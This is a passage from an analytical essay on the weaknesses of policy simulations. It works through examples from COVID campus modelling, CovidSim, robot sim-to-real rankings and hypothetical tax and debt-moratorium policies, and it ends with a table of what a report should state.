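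On 16 August Brent Roberts, who directed the university's Center for Social and Behavioral Science, warned that more students would break the rules "than we care to admit". A few days later the modellers told reporters that they had allowed for some rule-breaking, as WBEZ's *We're ready for it* (2020) reported, but they hadn't allowed for the kind that mattered. Analysts should be suspicious of any assumption about behaviour that merely restates the rule, such as "people who test positive isolate".

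The remedy is to ask people who know the population how its members might ignore or evade the policy, then simulate each answer. This requires estimates for behaviour that nobody has measured. Smith told The Daily Illini that modellers don't like to make up numbers when data don't exist. Her reluctance is understandable, but leaving the behaviour out assumes that it never happens. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how modellers at Cornell University chose plausible ranges for uncertain inputs, based on what they knew in June 2020, and ran 2,000 combinations. Such ranges help only with behaviour the model already includes, so modellers need to list the possible evasions first.

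### One mistake in every variant

The British government relied partly on a simulation called CovidSim in March and April 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) varied its inputs in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. Of 940 inputs, 19 mattered most, and the simulation magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300 percent. Three inputs accounted for half of the variation in the results, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021). They were the disease's latency period, how long infected people take to isolate, and how well social distancing works. The last two depend on behaviour, and the Illinois model had in effect assumed the best case for isolation.

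Edeling and colleagues also found that CovidSim's predictions were substantially biased and matched the observed data poorly. They conclude that measuring uncertainty about the inputs isn't enough, because the model's structure and the assumed scenario may also be wrong. Varying the inputs can't reveal an error in an equation that every run uses.

Agreement among such runs can look like strong evidence. Suppose 20 variants of a simulation each estimate how much better policy A is than policy B, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of only 5/√20, or about 1.1. But variants usually share code, data and assumptions. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.8, the standard deviation of the average is

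5 × √(0.8 + 0.2/20) = 4.5

The variants differ from their own average by only about 2.2 points, but that average is typically off by twice as much. Twenty such variants contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

The car-tax forecasts that varied only the noise in people's choices had this fault, because every variant assumed patient buyers. The six populations in Zhao and colleagues' tax experiments differed in tastes, but all earned coins in the same simulated economy.

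To detect a shared mistake, an analyst can compare the spread of the variants' predictions with their error on held-out data. If 20 variants predict that 58 to 62 percent of households in a held-out town will buy, but only 45 percent do, adding another variant won't help. A second model might help if it shares as little as possible with the first. For the car tax, it could be a forecast based on another country's reform. But a second model takes time and money, and people who have read the same literature may build the same mistake into it. An easier option is to widen the reported range by the held-out error, although the error under the new policy could be larger.

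### Picking a winner from among the errors

Suppose a ministry simulates 20 policies that are in fact equally good. The simulation's error for each is independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy that comes first is the one with the luckiest error. The probability that all 20 errors are below x is

Φ(x/5)²⁰

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. This reaches one half when x is about 9.1, and the average of the largest error is 9.3. The apparent winner therefore looks about 9 points better than it is. With 1,000 policies the figure is about 16, and an algorithm that searches for the best tax schedule may easily try more than that.

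Errors that are the same for every policy cancel when policies are compared, so a correlation of 0.8 between the policies' errors reduces the overstatement for 20 policies from about 9 points to about 4. Running the simulation more times doesn't reduce the overstatement, because the same errors recur in every run.

Searching can still be worthwhile when some policies are better than others. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ, the errors have one of σ, and both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average policy that is real is, on average,

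τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ and σ both equal to 5, the winner of 20 looks about 13 points better than average but is really about 7 points better. The ministry has found a good policy but will gain less than it expected. If τ is only 1, the winner looks 9.5 points better than average but is really only 0.4 points better.

A robotics experiment illustrates the problem of choosing between nearly equal options. When a program learns in simulation to make a robot walk, its score eventually levels off but keeps fluctuating, and engineers have to pick one of many saved versions for the real machine. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, ranked 13 such versions of a humanoid robot's controller by how well the real robot stepped in place, then compared this ranking with rankings from simulation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for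 unrelated ones, was below 0.25. A simulated adversarial test, in which a second program had learned to push each robot off balance, matched the real ranking slightly less well. The ranking by training score correlated negatively with the real one.

A correlation of 0.25 among 13 controllers could easily be chance. It is also close to what we should expect if the controllers perform almost equally well. When the simulation's errors are five times as large as the real differences between them, the expected correlation is about 0.2.

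In a second test, the real robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees under five other controllers. The simulated and real rankings matched perfectly when the score covered every measured aspect of the robot's movement. When the score counted only how steady its torso was, the correlation was −0.3. With five controllers, unrelated rankings give a correlation at least that far from zero about two times in three, so the negative sign means little. But the drop from a perfect match shows that a simulation can rank the same controllers on the same ground accurately by one measure and poorly by another.

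Khor and Weng recommend ranking controllers by their worst score within some distance of the simulated results. At the most favourable distances, this raised the correlation to 0.55 in the first test and 0.9 in the second. However, they could identify those distances only by comparing the results with the real rankings, which an analyst wouldn't have in advance, so the improvement comes partly from selection. They also offer a proof that their method never ranks worse than the simulation alone, but it assumes that scores vary less in the worst case, which isn't always true. If a robot falls 10 percent of the time and the worst case doubles that, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

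Physical robots are only an analogy for people. The experiment ranked controllers, which are rules for how to behave, whereas a ministry ranks policies that people respond to. A robot doesn't read announcements or expect a tax cut to end, and the laws of physics stay the same whichever controller the engineers choose. Engineers can also repeat the real test many times. The experiment shows that simulated rankings can be unreliable even without the complications that people add, but it doesn't estimate how often simulations misrank taxes.

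One sign of selection error is that the predicted gain keeps growing as the search goes on but shrinks when the analyst scores the winner in another simulation. The AI Economist's predicted advantage over the Saez formula, for instance, largely disappeared with real participants. An analyst can reduce the problem by reserving a separately built simulation for scoring the finalists. Piloting both the winner and the runner-up is better still but costs more. The analyst can also scale down the predicted lead with the formula above, but that requires estimating σ from past comparisons between simulated and real people.

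### Policies that change what people want

Inferring a reward helps predict a policy's effects only if people still want the same things afterwards. Some policies are meant to change what people want. WOSU reported that after the outbreak in Illinois, the university began surveying students to learn how to persuade them to protect the wider community. Suppose such a campaign tells students nothing new about the virus but makes them care more about other people. A simulation with a fixed reward will predict no effect, regardless of the data.

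Other policies may change what people want by accident, and a debt moratorium could be one of them. Take the earlier household that dreads default, with a reward of −0.2 for each year in it, and suppose that seeing many neighbours miss payments halves that dread. During the moratorium this doesn't affect borrowing, because the risk of default is the same whether or not a household borrows. Then the moratorium ends and the old risks return. A simulation with a fixed reward predicts that new households will borrow 38 percent of the time, as before. With the dread halved, the long-run values are

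saving: 1.18 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09

borrowing: 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

and about 47 percent borrow. A pilot that stopped collecting data when the moratorium ended would miss the change entirely.

If behaviour doesn't return to its old level after a moratorium ends, the policy may have changed people's preferences. It may instead have changed their beliefs, because households may now expect another moratorium in the next crisis. Surveys before, during and after the policy could help to distinguish the two by asking people what they expect and how they feel about default.

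An analyst who suspects that households dread default less as more neighbours miss payments can make that dread part of the model's state. The reward function stays fixed, but it now depends on dread as well. Fitting this model requires data on how attitudes changed as defaults rose, which a survey of assets and debts doesn't provide. Welfare also becomes harder to judge, because a household that no longer dreads default is better off by its new standards even if its finances are the same. A government could therefore raise measured welfare just by making people care less about default, so the analyst should report welfare by both the old and new standards.

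### Ranges so wide that only inaction passes

An analyst might respond to these problems by testing every conceivable behaviour. Suppose the finance ministry assumes that car buyers are patient but lets the noise in their choices follow any distribution. In the worst case, nobody buys a car if the tax is due at purchase. The guaranteed revenue from 100 households, in the same units as before, is then 0 if the ministry collects the tax at purchase, 56 if it waits two years and 59 if it keeps the existing tax. A ministry that uses maximin will keep the existing tax.

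Widening the range further will not change that choice, because it can only lower the worst case for the alternatives. Every model in the set has to fit what people did under the existing tax, so that tax's revenue is 59 in all of them. The existing policy looks safe because the analyst has assumed that the future under it will resemble the past, which is often untrue when a government is considering drastic action. In Illinois, the modellers expected doing nothing to be by far the most dangerous option, with as many as 30,000 infections in the first month, according to WBEZ. Default rates from normal years are also a poor guide to defaults in a financial crisis without a moratorium.

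An outsider should be suspicious of a robustness claim if the current policy ranks first and its score never varies, or if nobody on the team can describe the people who would behave as the worst case requires.

The analyst can report the point at which the ranking changes, rather than a single verdict for one wide range. In the car example, if only buyers' patience is uncertain, collecting the tax at purchase raises more than the existing tax only if their discount factor is above about 0.93. Officials can then discuss whether car buyers are that patient, and look for evidence. The analyst should also simulate inaction under changing conditions, such as rising unemployment. A policy with many uncertain inputs will have many such thresholds, and somebody must still judge what is plausible. Formal methods also require that judgement. Khor and Weng, for example, leave users to choose how far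 the worst case may be from the simulation.

### What a report should state

Readers can check policy advice for these failures only if the report gives them enough information. Suppose a ministry wants as few defaults as possible, provided that no more than half of households borrow, because banks couldn't fund more. It is considering a moratorium and a fee on new loans worth 0.3 to a household. With the households from the earlier example, 25 in every 100 default under the existing rules, 22 with the fee and 10 under the moratorium. The analyst recommends the moratorium, and the report could look like this:

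| What to state | Entry for the debt moratorium |
|---|---|
| Where the data come from | Households under the old credit rules, where default follows borrowing 50 percent of the time and saving 10 percent. None of them had experienced a moratorium. |
| Assumed model of choice | Softmax with unit noise, a discount factor of 0.9 and correct beliefs about risk. The moratorium doesn't change how people feel about default. |
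| Which predictions the data identify | The fee's effect on borrowing. The data don't identify borrowing under the moratorium, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The figure of 10 defaults doesn't depend on what people want, but it does depend on the assumed risks. |
| Variation tested | Reward for a year in default from 0 to −0.2. Risk of default after borrowing under the moratorium from 10 to 50 percent. Not tested: banks that lend less, and households that haven't heard of the moratorium. |
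| What overtakes the winner, and when | The fee, if households dislike a year in default by more than 0.14, because more than half would then borrow under the moratorium. Also the fee, if borrowers still default more than about 40 percent of the time. |
| Evidence from real people | None under a moratorium. |
| What would withdraw the advice | More than half of a random sample of 1,000 eligible households take out a loan. |

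The fourth row lists what the analyst did not test, so that readers know which assumptions nobody has checked. Ye and colleagues argue that readers need this information for simulations with language models. If a language model simulates the households, the report should also include an audit card.

The table shows that no plausible change in what households want affects the predicted number of defaults, which strengthens the case for the moratorium. But the advice also depends on borrowing staying below half, and nothing in the data supports that. A ministry that cared only about defaults could concentrate on checking the assumed risks, while one that also cared about borrowing would need to run a pilot first.

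The ministry chose the limit on borrowing, and another government might set a different one or none. Lickel asks how crisis policy should weigh preventing defaults against maintaining spending on essentials and limiting inequality. She points out that the assumed reward can change who appears to benefit from a moratorium or a cash payment. A full report would therefore repeat the fifth row for different groups, such as households with and without savings.

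The last row matters because forecasters can usually find a reason to wait for more data. In Illinois, more than 300 people tested positive in students' first week back on campus, and Goldenfeld considered this consistent with his forecast. If the report had stated in advance how many cases would show that students weren't isolating, there would have been less to argue about. The proposed threshold for the moratorium is reasonably sensitive. If 55 percent of households really borrow, the share in a sample of 1,000 will exceed one half about 99.9 percent of the time, and it almost never will if the true figure is 38 percent.

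Withdrawing the advice and ending the moratorium are separate steps. If the moratorium ended, households that borrowed because of it would again face the old risk of default, so the ministry should decide beforehand how to protect them. If the ministry announces that the moratorium will end once too many people borrow, some households will hurry to borrow before then. The analyst should therefore simulate the moratorium together with its ending rule, since people will respond to both.
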